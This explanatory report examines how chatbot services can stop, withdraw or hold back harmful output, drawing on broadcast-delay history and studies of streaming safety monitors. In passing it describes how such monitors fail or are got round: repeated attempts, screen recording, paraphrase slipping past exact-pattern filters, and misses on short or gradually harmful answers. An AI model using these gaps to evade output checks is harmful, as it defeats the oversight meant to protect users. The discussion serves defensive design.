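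When participants learned who the source was just before each statement, a credible accuser strengthened the continued influence and a credible source for the retraction weakened it. Credibility made no difference for participants who learned the source only afterwards. Hey and colleagues conclude that people build a mental picture of the event as they read and don't fully revise it later. This fits earlier experiments, in which retractions worked better when they offered another explanation, but often still didn't work completely.

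By that standard, deleting a false claim and changing the subject is a poor correction. Readers aren't told that the claim was wrong or what is true instead. Some may decide that it was true but sensitive, as several of DeepSeek's deleted answers were. A health service that withdraws a wrong dose should therefore admit the error and give the right dose, and a customer service bot that has quoted a wrong refund deadline should likewise correct it.

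Participants in the experiments had time to read the whole claim before the correction, but when a chatbot quickly withdraws a sentence, the user may still be reading 60 words above it. That user has no false belief to correct, and a notice that repeats the wrong dose would introduce them to it. Giving only the right dose, with a warning to ignore any other figure, would help both readers who saw the wrong dose and those who didn't.

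All of this depends on noticing the error. A monitor trained to detect threats or bomb recipes will probably miss a wrong refund deadline, since its wording doesn't look dangerous. Checking the response against the company's records would be more useful, but it may take longer than scoring the text for harmfulness.

### Long instructions and people who want them

For long instructions, an early stop may be enough by itself. In the ordinary case, 23 harmful words appear before the cut. That is 8 percent of a 300-word recipe, and may be little more than the title and the first ingredient. With the filter that reports 1,000 characters late, 185 of the 300 words appear, or 62 percent, and the stop loses much of its value.

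These percentages are less reassuring for a recipe that begins with ingredients and quantities, which may be all an expert needs.

How much withdrawal helps also depends on whether the reader wanted the text. Someone who comes across harmful text by accident has no reason to save it, so withdrawal can limit the harm to the few words they read. A person who asked for dangerous instructions may record the screen from the start and keep everything that appears. Withdrawal is then hardly better than just stopping the response, and the service has to limit how much text it shows.

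A determined person can also try again. If the monitor catches a share c of harmful answers, and each attempt is independent of the others, then

chance of at least one uncut answer in n attempts = 1 − cⁿ.

If a monitor catches 84 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 58 percent chance of at least one complete answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a monitor that recognises the request itself is likely to catch it every time. Ablove and colleagues found that services which blocked a question before answering it did so very consistently. When a general chatbot receives the same dangerous request repeatedly, it can therefore do more by refusing the request or limiting the account than by withdrawing each answer a little sooner.

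In customer service, by contrast, few people are looking for harmful text, so withdrawing it quickly protects a larger share of those who might see it. If the chatbot insults a customer, the company may still have to deal with a screenshot. Companion apps and health services have some users who seek harmful text and others who don't, and sometimes the same person is both. Someone in crisis may ask for details of a suicide method one evening and be relieved the next morning that the app did not provide them. The app should assume that this user will keep any text that reaches them, and should also take care over what it shows in place of the withdrawn text.

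## What broadcast delay does and where it fails

Many radio and television stations delay live programmes by a few seconds so that staff can remove a swear word or a violent scene before it airs, because they can't withdraw it afterwards. Chatbot services can delay text in the same way, and more than seventy years of broadcasting show when a delay helps.

### The buffer and the button

In a delayed radio broadcast, sound from the studio enters a buffer and comes out several seconds later. An operator listens to the studio live while the audience hears the delayed sound. If a caller swears, the operator presses a "dump" button, which switches the station from the delayed sound to the live sound. Whatever was still in the buffer, including the swear word, never airs. With a seven-second delay, the operator has seven seconds to hear the word, decide and press the button, and pressing it makes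 the audience miss seven seconds of the programme.

The station is then live and has no protection until the buffer refills. Digital delay machines, which Eventide introduced in the late 1970s, refill it by stretching the pauses in speech so slightly that listeners don't notice. This takes about a minute, as the machine spreads 53 seconds of talk over 60. If the caller swears again ten seconds later, the buffer holds only about one second. Television crews often mute or bleep the word instead, which leaves the buffer full, but they have to time it exactly.

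Broadcast delay began partly as a way around a rule. In the early 1950s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, did not let stations air telephone calls live, but it allowed recorded calls if the caller heard a beep every 15 seconds. When the station WKAP in Allentown, Pennsylvania, started a call-in show in 1952, it taped the calls and played them back six seconds later from a second playback head further along the tape, so that each call counted as a recording. The station also wanted its host to be able to delete profanity, and other stations adopted the delay for that purpose.

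No rule seems to have set the customary delay of about seven seconds, which is probably a compromise. An operator needs a few seconds to be sure of what a caller said, but with a longer delay, each press of the button cuts more harmless talk. Longer tape delays also took up more space. At 7.5 inches per second, a common speed for studio recorders, a six-second delay needed 45 inches of tape between the two heads.

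### Fines and wider delays

American networks used delay mainly to block bad language until February 2004, when CBS showed Janet Jackson's bare breast during the Super Bowl halftime show. The exposure lasted nine-sixteenths of a second and led to a $550,000 penalty, which an appeals court overturned (TheWrap, *Full Appeals Court Ruling on Super Bowl Fine*). The five-second delay CBS had been using for live programmes covered only the sound (Los Angeles Times, 2004).

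For the Grammy Awards a few days later, CBS delayed both sound and pictures by five minutes. With that much time, editors can cut a scene and stretch the remaining material to fill the gap, according to TV Technology's *Grammy Get Flash-Proofed*. A CBS spokesman later told Today that there had been nothing to cut.

The FCC (2004) ruled that a single expletive could break the law, even if the station had not intended to air it. The case concerned the singer Bono, who had sworn while accepting a Golden Globe on NBC the year before. The FCC reasoned that stations could easily have bleeped the word by delaying the broadcast, and it urged them to do so in future. It imposed no fine, because its earlier decisions had allowed such slips. Two commissioners wanted to fine NBC anyway and thought the network should have used a five-minute delay if necessary, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

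The maximum fine also rose. It was $27,500 when the Los Angeles Times' *Super Bowl Fallout Still Shaking Things Up* described a bill to raise it tenfold. By late 2006 it was $325,000 per violation, according to the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman's advice to broadcasters, *Reaffirmed Principles and New “Clarifications” of the FCC’s Obscenity, Indecency and Profanity* (2006).

Even so, the five-minute delay did not become standard. CBS planned only five to ten seconds for the 2005 Grammys, and ABC kept to five seconds for the Oscars. The pressure affected what the networks delayed more than how long they delayed it. They now delayed pictures as well as sound, and some delayed sport as well as entertainment. Next TV's *ABC to Tape-Delay Super Bowl* reports that ABC put the whole 2006 game on a five-second delay.

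Most of the estimated cost of broadcast delay was for staff. In *Joint Comments* (2006), a filing to the FCC by Fox, CBS, NBC Universal and NBC Telemundo, Fox's head of engineering estimated the cost of delaying all live programmes made by the company's 35 local stations. The equipment would cost $3.5 million and last five years, or $0.7 million a year. The staff to run it would cost at least $16 million a year, about 96 percent of the total.

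The networks had reason to stress the difficulties because they were arguing against the FCC's rules, but their examples are specific. At the 2003 Billboard Music Awards, a Fox operator blocked one expletive from the presenter Nicole Richie and missed two more within seconds. At another show, an employee cut part of a song to remove an expletive that nobody had sung. The FCC did not accept Fox's five-second delay as an adequate defence, replying that Fox knew how Richie talked and had given her a script likely to prompt swearing. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside several of the FCC's rulings from this period because the FCC had not given broadcasters fair notice of its stricter policy.

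### Failures with time to spare

In September 2012, Fox News was showing a car chase in Arizona when the driver got out, ran from the road and shot himself. The anchor, Shepard Smith, apologised on air within minutes. NDTV reported that Fox said it had put the helicopter pictures on a five-second delay and blamed a "severe human error" for airing the shooting.

Smith's account, in Next TV's *Fox News Channel's Shep Smith Apologizes for Accidentally Airing Live Suicide*, adds that Fox created the delay only when the man left the car. Smith stopped talking for about ten seconds while the crew set it up, but the producers then failed to switch to a commercial in time. However, the Arizona Court of Appeals wrote in *Rodriguez v. Fox News* (2015) that Fox did not use its usual delay at all. The court was dismissing a lawsuit before trial and did not have to settle what happened in the control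 room, so its statement is weak evidence against Fox's version.

If Fox's version is right, the producers had five seconds to react to something unmistakable, which should have been enough for a person with a finger on the button. They also had some warning, since WGBH (2012) describes the man running down a dirt road and onto grass before the shot. Poynter (2012) points out that a delay still depends on someone pressing "dump", and that Fox could have recorded the chase and shown parts of it afterwards. The man's two older sons found the clip on YouTube a few hours later and learned from it that their father was dead.

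In February 2026, the BBC broadcast the BAFTA film awards with a two-hour delay, about a thousand times as long as the one in talk radio. John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome, involuntarily shouted a racial slur while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award, and the slur still aired on BBC One.

The BBC knew that Davidson might shout offensive words and had promised to edit them out. According to the director general's letter to Parliament, described in TheWrap's *BBC Director General Explains How ‘Sinners’ Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast* (2026), the editors did not hear the slur the first time. Within ten minutes, they heard Davidson shout it again during a different award and cut it. When someone told them that a slur had been shouted, they thought it was the one they had already removed.

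The warning reached people who could still act on it, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Another two hours would have helped only if someone had used them to listen to the recording again. The editors had enough time to edit, since RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reports that they cut a ceremony of about three hours to fit a two-hour slot.

The BBC was also slow to withdraw the programme, which stayed on iPlayer, its streaming service, until the next morning because staff were unsure whether the slur could be heard on the recording. The BBC's complaints unit found that leaving it up made the offence worse, according to Screen Daily (2026). Irish Examiner's *Bafta admits ‘structural weaknesses’ over racial slur broadcast at film awards* (2026) reports that a separate review for BAFTA found problems with planning and with the procedures for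 passing on warnings.

### Live video with nobody at the button

Online platforms carry far more live video than any staff could watch. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast an attack on Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook Live. According to the company's figures in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the video started, 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

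At most 5 percent of those views were live, but copies spread much further. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on another site. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million during upload, before anyone could see them there, and took down the other 300,000 after they were posted. Checking uploads before they appeared stopped four in five of these copies because Facebook now had the original to compare them with. Many of the rest had probably been re-edited or filmed from a screen, which made them harder to match.

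In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen explained why Facebook did not delay live video as television does. Rosen wrote that a delay would not help because Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day. Rosen's main objection was that Facebook relied on viewers to report dangerous videos, and a delay would also hold up their reports and any call to the police for help.

Both objections are reasonable for a platform whose software can't recognise the attack. Facebook's detection system did not flag the video, so a delay would have shown viewers the same video a little later. Waiting for a viewer's report would not have worked either, since viewers can't report a video they haven't seen. The objections are much weaker once a program can reliably judge every broadcast while it is still in the buffer.

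### How a chatbot differs

A chatbot service already has a program that can monitor every answer, although it misses some harmful ones. So the number of answers is less of an obstacle than it was for Facebook, and the service doesn't need to pay someone to sit at a button. The monitor also needs less time. At 150 spoken words per minute, a seven-second delay gives a radio operator 17 or 18 words in which to notice a problem and act. The best research monitors typically need a similar amount, 4 to 13 words. But a chatbot streaming 50 tokens per second writes 18 words in half a second, so holding back that much text delays the reader by half a second instead of seven.

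An automated monitor is also less likely to repeat the BBC's mistake. Its alarm can mark a particular place in the text, so software that acts on it won't confuse one slur with another ten minutes later. But its mistakes are more systematic. While a momentarily distracted operator misses one word on one night, a monitor that doesn't recognise a certain kind of insult may miss it in every conversation until someone retrains it, however long the service delays the text.

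Text has no live event to keep up with, so a delay causes even less trouble. A radio caller keeps talking whatever the operator does, and a station that has used up its delay has to stretch the programme to rebuild it. Fox had to interrupt its presenter to create a delay mid-broadcast. A server can pause for two seconds when a sentence looks doubtful, let a second monitor check it, and then send all the waiting words at once if the sentence is harmless. If it is harmful, the model can write a different answer, whereas a broadcaster can only bleep it out or cut to a commercial.

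A delay is also less valuable when text appears faster than people can read it, at least where the service can remove what it has shown. Television viewers see each moment as it airs, so cutting a scene after it has aired doesn't protect anyone who was watching. In nine-sixteenths of a second, the length of the image that got CBS into trouble, an average reader reads about two words while the chatbot adds 21 to the screen. Removing text quickly can therefore make a delay unnecessary for many readers, but not when the harm is in the opening words or someone is recording the screen.

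A delay is also less valuable for a chatbot than for television because each answer reaches only one person, unless that person publishes it. Still, if a service produces a billion answers a day and one in a million shows a slur that a short delay would have caught, 1,000 people see one every day. Because they see them in separate conversations, there may be no public outcry to alert the company, and the only person who sees a dangerous answer may be the user who asked for it.

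Because each chatbot answer has one reader, the service can choose a delay for each conversation, whereas a television network has to pick one for its whole audience, including the many viewers who would not mind a swear word. The service can hold text back in a school's homework helper and stream it without delay to a programmer, or start holding it back halfway through a conversation that has become worrying.

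## Holding text back until it is checked

An ordinary chatbot with a quick monitor has to hold back about 31 tokens, or 0.4 seconds of text, to keep harmful words off the screen. If its filter can be 1,000 characters late, it has to hold back about three seconds of text.

### What happens inside the buffer

In the cleaning products example, the third sentence turned into instructions for making a poisonous gas. With a buffer, the server holds the first sentence in memory while the monitor checks it together with the user's request. The monitor classifies it as harmless, so the server releases it while the model is already writing the second sentence, which passes in the same way. When the monitor flags the third, the server stops the model and discards whatever is still in the buffer. The reader sees two sentences of safety advice, followed by any message the service has prepared.

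The server has to check each chunk before sending it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that adds each new chunk to the text so far, checks the combined text, and only then sends or withholds the chunk. A filter that sends each chunk before checking it will find a forbidden phrase a moment later but can't take back the text it has already sent.

Even in this order, a buffer that empties after every successful check hides the chunk that completes the harmful text but not the chunks that led up to it. In Frost's demonstration, the filter must block any answer that contains both "color" and "shape". It releases "color" when that word arrives, because either word alone is allowed. It then withholds "shape", but "color" is already on the screen.

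A service can reduce this problem by holding cleared text a little longer, for example by releasing token 100 only once the monitor has also cleared token 110. It can also use a timed buffer, as broadcasters do, and send each token after half a second unless the monitor has raised an alarm. If the monitor crashes or falls behind, a buffer that waits for clearance stops sending text, while a timed one sends unchecked text.

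After an alarm, a system can retry instead of ending the answer. *CARE* (2025) describes a method that rolls the text back, has the model critique its output, and uses that critique to guide a new attempt. If the discarded passage was still in the buffer, the reader sees only the new one.

### Releasing by tokens, by sentence or all at once

The simplest way to divide text for checking is into batches of a fixed number of tokens. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, a guide to software that passes text between apps and language models, uses 50 tokens per check as its example. Smaller batches allow quicker rejection but require more calls to the checking service.

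The table compares four units for a 400-token answer at 80 tokens per second. The wait is the time the first batch takes to fill, not counting the check.

| Unit of release | Tokens per batch | Wait for the first batch | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clause | 10 | 0.13 s | 40 |
| Average sentence | 27 | 0.34 s | 15 |
| Fixed batch, as in Kong's example | 50 | 0.63 s | 8 |
| Whole answer | 400 | 5 s | 1 |

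A fixed batch can end in the middle of a word or a telephone number, and a filter that checks each batch separately will miss a phrase split across two. Overlapping the batches helps, but Frost points out that no fixed overlap is enough for every rule. For example, if a rule forbids one word followed by another anywhere on the same line, the line can always be longer than the overlap.

Frost's filter instead records how much of each forbidden pattern has appeared so far. In about 100,000 test cases with texts split in different ways, it always made the same decision as a filter that reread everything from the start. It processed 16,384 characters in 30 milliseconds when they arrived in chunks of 64, compared with 97 milliseconds for rereading. With chunks of 512, rereading was faster, taking 12 milliseconds compared with 29. These results apply only to exact patterns, and text that expresses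 the same thing in other words will get past the filter.

Releasing text a sentence at a time gives the monitor a more complete thought to check, but the wait is uneven because sentences vary in length. Releasing the whole answer at once lets the monitor check all of it first, but the answer no longer streams. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to the company's guardrail software for developers, says this is the default and calls streaming "fast but less safe". A service can also end up holding the whole answer by accident. According to WSO2's *Streaming responses*, a single check that needs the complete text makes that company's gateway hold the entire answer, even if every other check could run on partial text.

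A service could also hold back only text that looks suspicious. In *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, marcus_johansson proposed filters for Drupal, a program for building websites. Each filter has a start pattern and a stop pattern. Text streams normally until the start pattern appears, then the software collects everything up to the stop pattern and releases, suppresses or rewrites it. This would suit card and telephone numbers, which begin recognisably, but would do little against an insult or a method of self-harm, which can begin with any word.

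### SentGuard's buffer of one clause

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that stays one "sentence" ahead of the display. While the model writes the third sentence, the monitor checks the text up to the end of the second, and the screen shows the first. The monitor is a language model with 4 billion parameters, which Yu and colleagues trained on about 60,000 full and partial conversations, cutting many of the unsafe answers just before or after the first unsafe sentence. The monitor labels the text so far as safe, uncertain or unsafe, and in the streaming tests an "uncertain" label was enough to stop an answer.

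The software splits text into "sentences" at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so the average "sentence" has only about ten tokens, or seven to eight words. It also splits at decimal points, so it would break "2.5 grams" in two.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe answers within the first two pieces and wrongly interrupted 7.41 percent of safe ones. These rates varied widely between test sets.

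| Test set | Caught in the first piece | Within two pieces | Within six pieces | Safe answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | about 4.8% |

The last false-alarm rate is calculated from the average and the other four. On BeaverTails, one unsafe answer in six got past the second piece. On Safe-RLHF, the monitor caught almost every unsafe answer but interrupted about one safe answer in seven. StreamSafe is the researchers' own test set, drawn from the same sources as the training data, so its results probably overstate the monitor's accuracy somewhat.

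A version trained only on complete answers caught 61 percent of the unsafe answers in WildGuardTest within two pieces. Adding partial conversations to the training raised that to 89 percent in the final version.

These percentages don't measure how much harmful text reached the screen, because Yu and colleagues count pieces from the start of the answer, not from where the harm starts. If the monitor catches harm in the fifth piece, where it starts, the reader sees none of it, but the answer doesn't count as caught within two pieces. An answer does count if the harm starts in the first piece and the alarm comes at the second, although the buffer has already released the first piece by then. On StreamSafe, 35 percent of the alarms for unsafe answers came at the second piece. Some of those first pieces were surely harmless, but most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start, as *SingProbe Technical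 Report* also found. Yu and colleagues warn that the buffer doesn't remove all exposure.

SentGuard's delay was estimated by replaying test answers as simulated streams. An average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late. SentGuard instead checks one piece while the model writes the next. If each check takes less time than writing a piece, only the last check adds delay, so at up to 160 tokens per second the answer finished 36 milliseconds late. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in 31 milliseconds, about 5 milliseconds less than a check takes, and the total delay was 102.5 milliseconds.

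When the check is slower than the writing, the delay is

added time = (pieces − 1) × (time per check − time to write a piece) + time per check.

At 750 tokens per second, the model writes the answer in 213 milliseconds, but delivering it with piece-by-piece checks takes about 380. If one check of the complete text also took 36 milliseconds, holding the whole answer until it was checked would deliver it sooner. With very fast models, the most cautious method may therefore also be the quickest, at least for short answers.

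### How large the buffer must be

A timed buffer has to contain everything that a stop would otherwise have left on the screen, so its minimum size is the same as the exposed text:

buffer = d + rL tokens, or d ÷ r + L seconds.

Here d is the detection delay in tokens, r is the speed of the stream in tokens per second, and L is the lag in seconds between the alarm and the cut. With r = 80, d = 7 and L = 0.3, the buffer must hold 7 + 80 × 0.3 = 31 tokens, or 0.39 seconds of the stream.

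The table gives the minimum for other speeds, always with a lag of 0.3 seconds.

| Detection delay | 20 tokens per second | 80 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 13 tokens, 0.65 s | 31 tokens, 0.39 s | 232 tokens, 0.31 s |
| 17 tokens | 23 tokens, 1.2 s | 41 tokens, 0.51 s | 242 tokens, 0.32 s |
| 27 tokens (one average sentence) | 33 tokens, 1.7 s | 51 tokens, 0.64 s | 252 tokens, 0.34 s |
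| 222 tokens (1,000 characters) | 228 tokens, 11.4 s | 246 tokens, 3.1 s | 447 tokens, 0.60 s |

With a faster model, the buffer must hold more tokens but delays the text for less time. At 750 tokens per second, even the late filter needs a delay of only 0.6 seconds, provided it can process the text that fast.

The delays of 7 and 17 tokens are medians from the tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, so a buffer of the median size would fully cover only about half of the alarms. Holding back one whole sentence is a better target, because 753 of the 773 alarms in the StreamGuard test came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. At 80 tokens per second, a 51-token buffer would have covered most of those 753 alarms and added a quarter of a second to the minimum delay. It would still fail for the 20 later alarms and for some unusually long sentences.

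A buffer that waits for clearance doesn't need the rL part, because a slow check only makes the text appear later. The server has to hold back only the last d tokens that the monitor has cleared. Kavumba and colleagues note that when the monitor is slower than the model, a buffered answer appears at roughly the monitor's pace. The slowest monitor they timed makes 105 decisions per second. If it checked every token, text from a model writing 750 tokens per second would appear at about 79 words per second, still about twenty times as fast as people read.

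### Showing text more slowly than the model writes it

A service can also gain checking time by slowing the display. If the model writes 80 tokens per second and the screen shows 10, the unseen text grows by 70 tokens every second. Ten tokens per second is 7.5 words per second, Carver's speed for skimming, so most people would still read more slowly than the text appears.

Let s be the speed of the display. A harmful passage that begins after h tokens would appear after h ÷ s seconds, and the cut takes effect after (h + d) ÷ r + L seconds. The cut comes first if

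h ≥ s × (d + rL) ÷ (r − s).

With s = 10 and the 7-token delay, the answer is 4.4 tokens, so pacing alone hides any harmful text that begins after about the fifth token. An initial pause of 0.4 seconds hides harmful text that begins earlier. Even with the filter that is 1,000 characters late, pacing is enough from the 36th token onward, or after about 26 words. The reader waits only once, at the beginning, and generation then gets further ahead of the display.

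Xiao and Yang studied pacing for a different reason, to save computing power. Their system slows down for difficult passages and speeds up for easy ones. It estimates difficulty either with the Gunning-Fog index, a formula based on sentence length and long words, or by having the language model add a hidden score from 1 to 10 after each segment. Satisfying 95 percent of readers took 13.2 words per second at a uniform speed, an average of 11.8 with the index, and an average of 10.95 with the model's scores, a saving of 16.8 percent over the uniform speed.

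The difference between easy and hard passages may be somewhat exaggerated. In a first experiment comparing a bedtime story with a text on economics, Xiao and Yang excluded 21 of 100 participants as inattentive. One ground for exclusion was preferring a faster speed for the economics text, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They applied the same checks to the main experiment.

Saving computing power also conflicts with gaining time to check. The savings come from slowing or pausing the model so it doesn't write far ahead of the reader, but a shorter lead leaves the monitor less time. A service could get some of both benefits by letting the model write at full speed until the lead is large enough, then slowing it to the display speed. If the model writes 80 tokens per second and the display shows 10, a lead of 51 tokens takes about 0.7 seconds to build.

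### Where holding back works badly

Pacing helps little when the model is slow. A model that writes 10 tokens per second can't get ahead of a display that shows 10 per second. Even a buffer of one average sentence would take 2.7 seconds to fill, during which the reader would see nothing new.

Short answers give the monitor little text to judge. An eight-word reply ends before a 31-token buffer is full, so the service is in effect checking the whole answer. That should make the decision easier, but *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that an alarm rule which needs a long run of suspicious tokens, or a high average score over many tokens, can't catch a very short harmful answer. These misses barely affect the overall score, because most test sets contain few short harmful answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore combines two rules, one that reacts to two suspicious tokens in a row and another to a single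 token with a higher score.

People who ask for code usually want the finished program. A pause of 0.4 seconds won't bother them, but pacing will, since a program of 2,000 tokens takes 25 seconds to write at 80 tokens per second and 200 seconds to display at 10. Xiao and Yang left code out of their study for this reason. They suggest a component that recognises from the request whether the user wants to read or to get a result, and sends code at full speed. A service that did this would lose the lead from pacing on those requests, and would have to use a fixed buffer or check the complete program before showing it.

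The hardest case is harm that becomes visible only over many sentences. In *ADTGuard*'s example of euphemistic ridicule, the monitor's score passed the threshold at token 105, after four suggestions had reached the reader. Holding back the previous 31 tokens would still have left 73 on the screen. Hiding them all would have required a 104-token buffer, which adds a delay of 1.3 seconds at 80 tokens per second. Another answer might become harmful only after 500 tokens. *ADTGuard* also includes a harmless 424-token discussion whose risk score never rose above 0.0036. If most harmless answers score that low, a service could keep the buffer short by default and lengthen it when the score starts to rise.

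A buffer that grows on suspicion works only if the score rises before the harm is complete. For ToRA, the typical peak score was 0.002 before the unsafe sentence and 0.984 after it began, so there was little warning. Such a buffer would help with gradual harm like the ridicule, but hardly at all with a sudden slur. No buffer, however long, helps with an answer that the monitor never flags.

### Why the buffer belongs on the server

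Xiao and Yang's system sends new text to the user's device and paces its display there. This is enough for comfortable reading, but the unchecked text has already left the provider's control, as it does with any queue in the browser. A buffer on the server keeps unchecked text there even if the connection is lost.

The server also has to hold text back on every route by which it can reach the user. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a page about its guardrails for language models, describes two routes for requesting a streamed answer. On the first, the guardrails hold back the full answer, evaluate it and then send it in one piece. On the second, they evaluate the answer and log the result, but the user receives the whole answer whatever the result. A developer who tests the first route and later switches to the second would lose the protection without seeing an error.

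If one company's app displays answers from another company's model, either company can run the buffer. The model's provider can stop text before it leaves the provider's servers, while the app's operator knows its users better and may want to hold back more for a children's product. The operator's buffer protects readers as long as it runs on the operator's server and not in the app.

### Voice assistants

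The text of a spoken answer is usually ready well before the audio finishes playing. OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents* describes checks that take advantage of this gap. They run on the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end, and can cut off the response while the assistant is still talking. OpenAI says the cutoff often comes before the user hears the unsafe words.

A hundred characters are about 17 words, which take nearly seven seconds to say. If the transcript arrives at 80 tokens per second, it reaches that length in about 0.3 seconds. With another 0.3 seconds for the check and the cut, the user would have heard one or two words. Developers can set a longer interval, such as 500 characters. Under the same assumptions, the user would then hear about four words before the first check could stop the speech. That protects well against dangerous instructions, but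 the user would still hear a slur in the opening words unless the app also briefly delayed the audio at the start.

After a spoken response is cut off, some of its audio may still be waiting to play. OpenAI's software clears this audio if the app uses a WebRTC connection, but with a WebSocket connection the developer has to stop playback on the user's device. If the developer forgets to do so, the app could go on reading out a sentence after the model has stopped.

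Developers can avoid the problem by having the app generate speech only after it has an approved text answer, a design OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes. Unapproved text never becomes sound, so there is nothing to clear from the queue.

All of these methods check words, and a transcript doesn't show a mocking tone. Yu and colleagues point out that harmful audio can unfold without clear sentence boundaries, so a monitor that analyzed the sound itself would need new units to check.

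## What a delay costs the user

Holding text back until it is checked adds a delay of about 0.4 to three seconds, depending on the monitor, and companies have some reason to fear waits. OpenAI at one point removed the feature that picks a model for each question from its free and cheapest plans, and gave those users its fastest model by default. The Decoder, crediting the news to WIRED, links the change to users' unwillingness to wait several minutes for a reasoning model, which is far longer than the delay from checking. Judging by the research so far, users would ask at most about one fewer follow-up question per 1,000 answers with a delay of 0.4 seconds, and false alarms would probably bother them more.

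### Waiting for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 American adults three writing or advice tasks and a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first word appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each prompt, depending on the person's group, and the rest followed at 25 tokens per second. To create the delay, the server collected GPT-4o's answer in memory and began releasing it when the time was up. A timed safety buffer works the same way, so the experiment comes close to testing one, although the server didn't check the text.

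The length of the delay made little difference to how many prompts participants sent or how often they copied text. The type of task mattered more. Participants sent an average of 6.2 prompts for tasks such as inventing a slogan and 5.1 for tasks such as advising a coworker. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Trust and frustration did not differ reliably between delays.

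Many people didn't notice the wait. Only 66 percent of the 9-second group and 82 percent of the 20-second group reported a delay. Of the 140 participants across all groups who reported one, 45 percent said it made little or no difference, 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14 percent suspected a technical problem.

These ratings are a poor reason to slow a chatbot down on purpose. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can mislead people into overestimating how much thought went into the answer. A safety delay at least has a real purpose, which the service can explain.

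People seem less patient when they talk to a machine than when they type to one, so a voice assistant probably has to reply sooner than a text chatbot. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people speak with characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. At 4 seconds, participants found the replies slower but did not rate the characters reliably worse in other ways. At 6.5 seconds, they felt less engaged than at 1.5 and were less willing to talk to the character again. A thinking gesture and a phrase like "Hmm, let's see" made the longer waits seem shorter, but a loading icon with a sound had no reliable effect.

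### Waiting for the last word

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who were free to leave. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government site where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question, compare the answers, and can then vote or ask a follow-up. They analysed 324,029 conversations and measured how long each answer took to arrive in full. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower answer.

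Long answers take longer to write, and hard questions tend to get long answers, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead compared each answer's time with the usual time for the same model and length of text. They also studied the slowdowns that affect everyone when a provider is busy, for reasons unrelated to any one visitor's question. The two methods gave similar results. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent.

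Most of that loss came from very long waits. The researchers sorted the conversations into ten groups by speed. The fastest eight had median waits of 10 to 40 seconds, and their follow-up rates were all less than half a point from the fastest group's. Compared with the fastest group, the rate was 0.9 points lower in the ninth group, where the median wait was 55 seconds, and 3.6 points lower in the slowest, where it was 111 seconds.

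They found a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to collect their conversations. The median reply took 6 seconds, and users sent another message after 39 percent of replies. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, users were 1.4 percentage points less likely to continue after the second-fastest tenth and 2.2 points less likely after the slowest, so most of the drop came between the two fastest tenths.

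The WildChat result is weaker than its size suggests. When the researchers relied on congestion alone, the effect came mainly from later replies in a conversation and from the old GPT-3.5 models. They could not distinguish the effect from zero for GPT-4-class models. In both sources, people may also stop asking because the answer was good enough.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to save money. When someone asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to pause briefly between pieces of text, like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of questions.

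This accident created a natural experiment. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received votes picking a winner both when streamed and when shown all at once. The texts won 57 percent of these votes when streamed and 29 percent when shown all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once. The site's designers had expected that faster answers might seem more reliable.

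Replays received fewer thumbs-up than new answers, partly because of the contrast with another answer still streaming beside them. But they still received fewer when both answers on the screen were replays. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, and the votes don't distinguish between these explanations.

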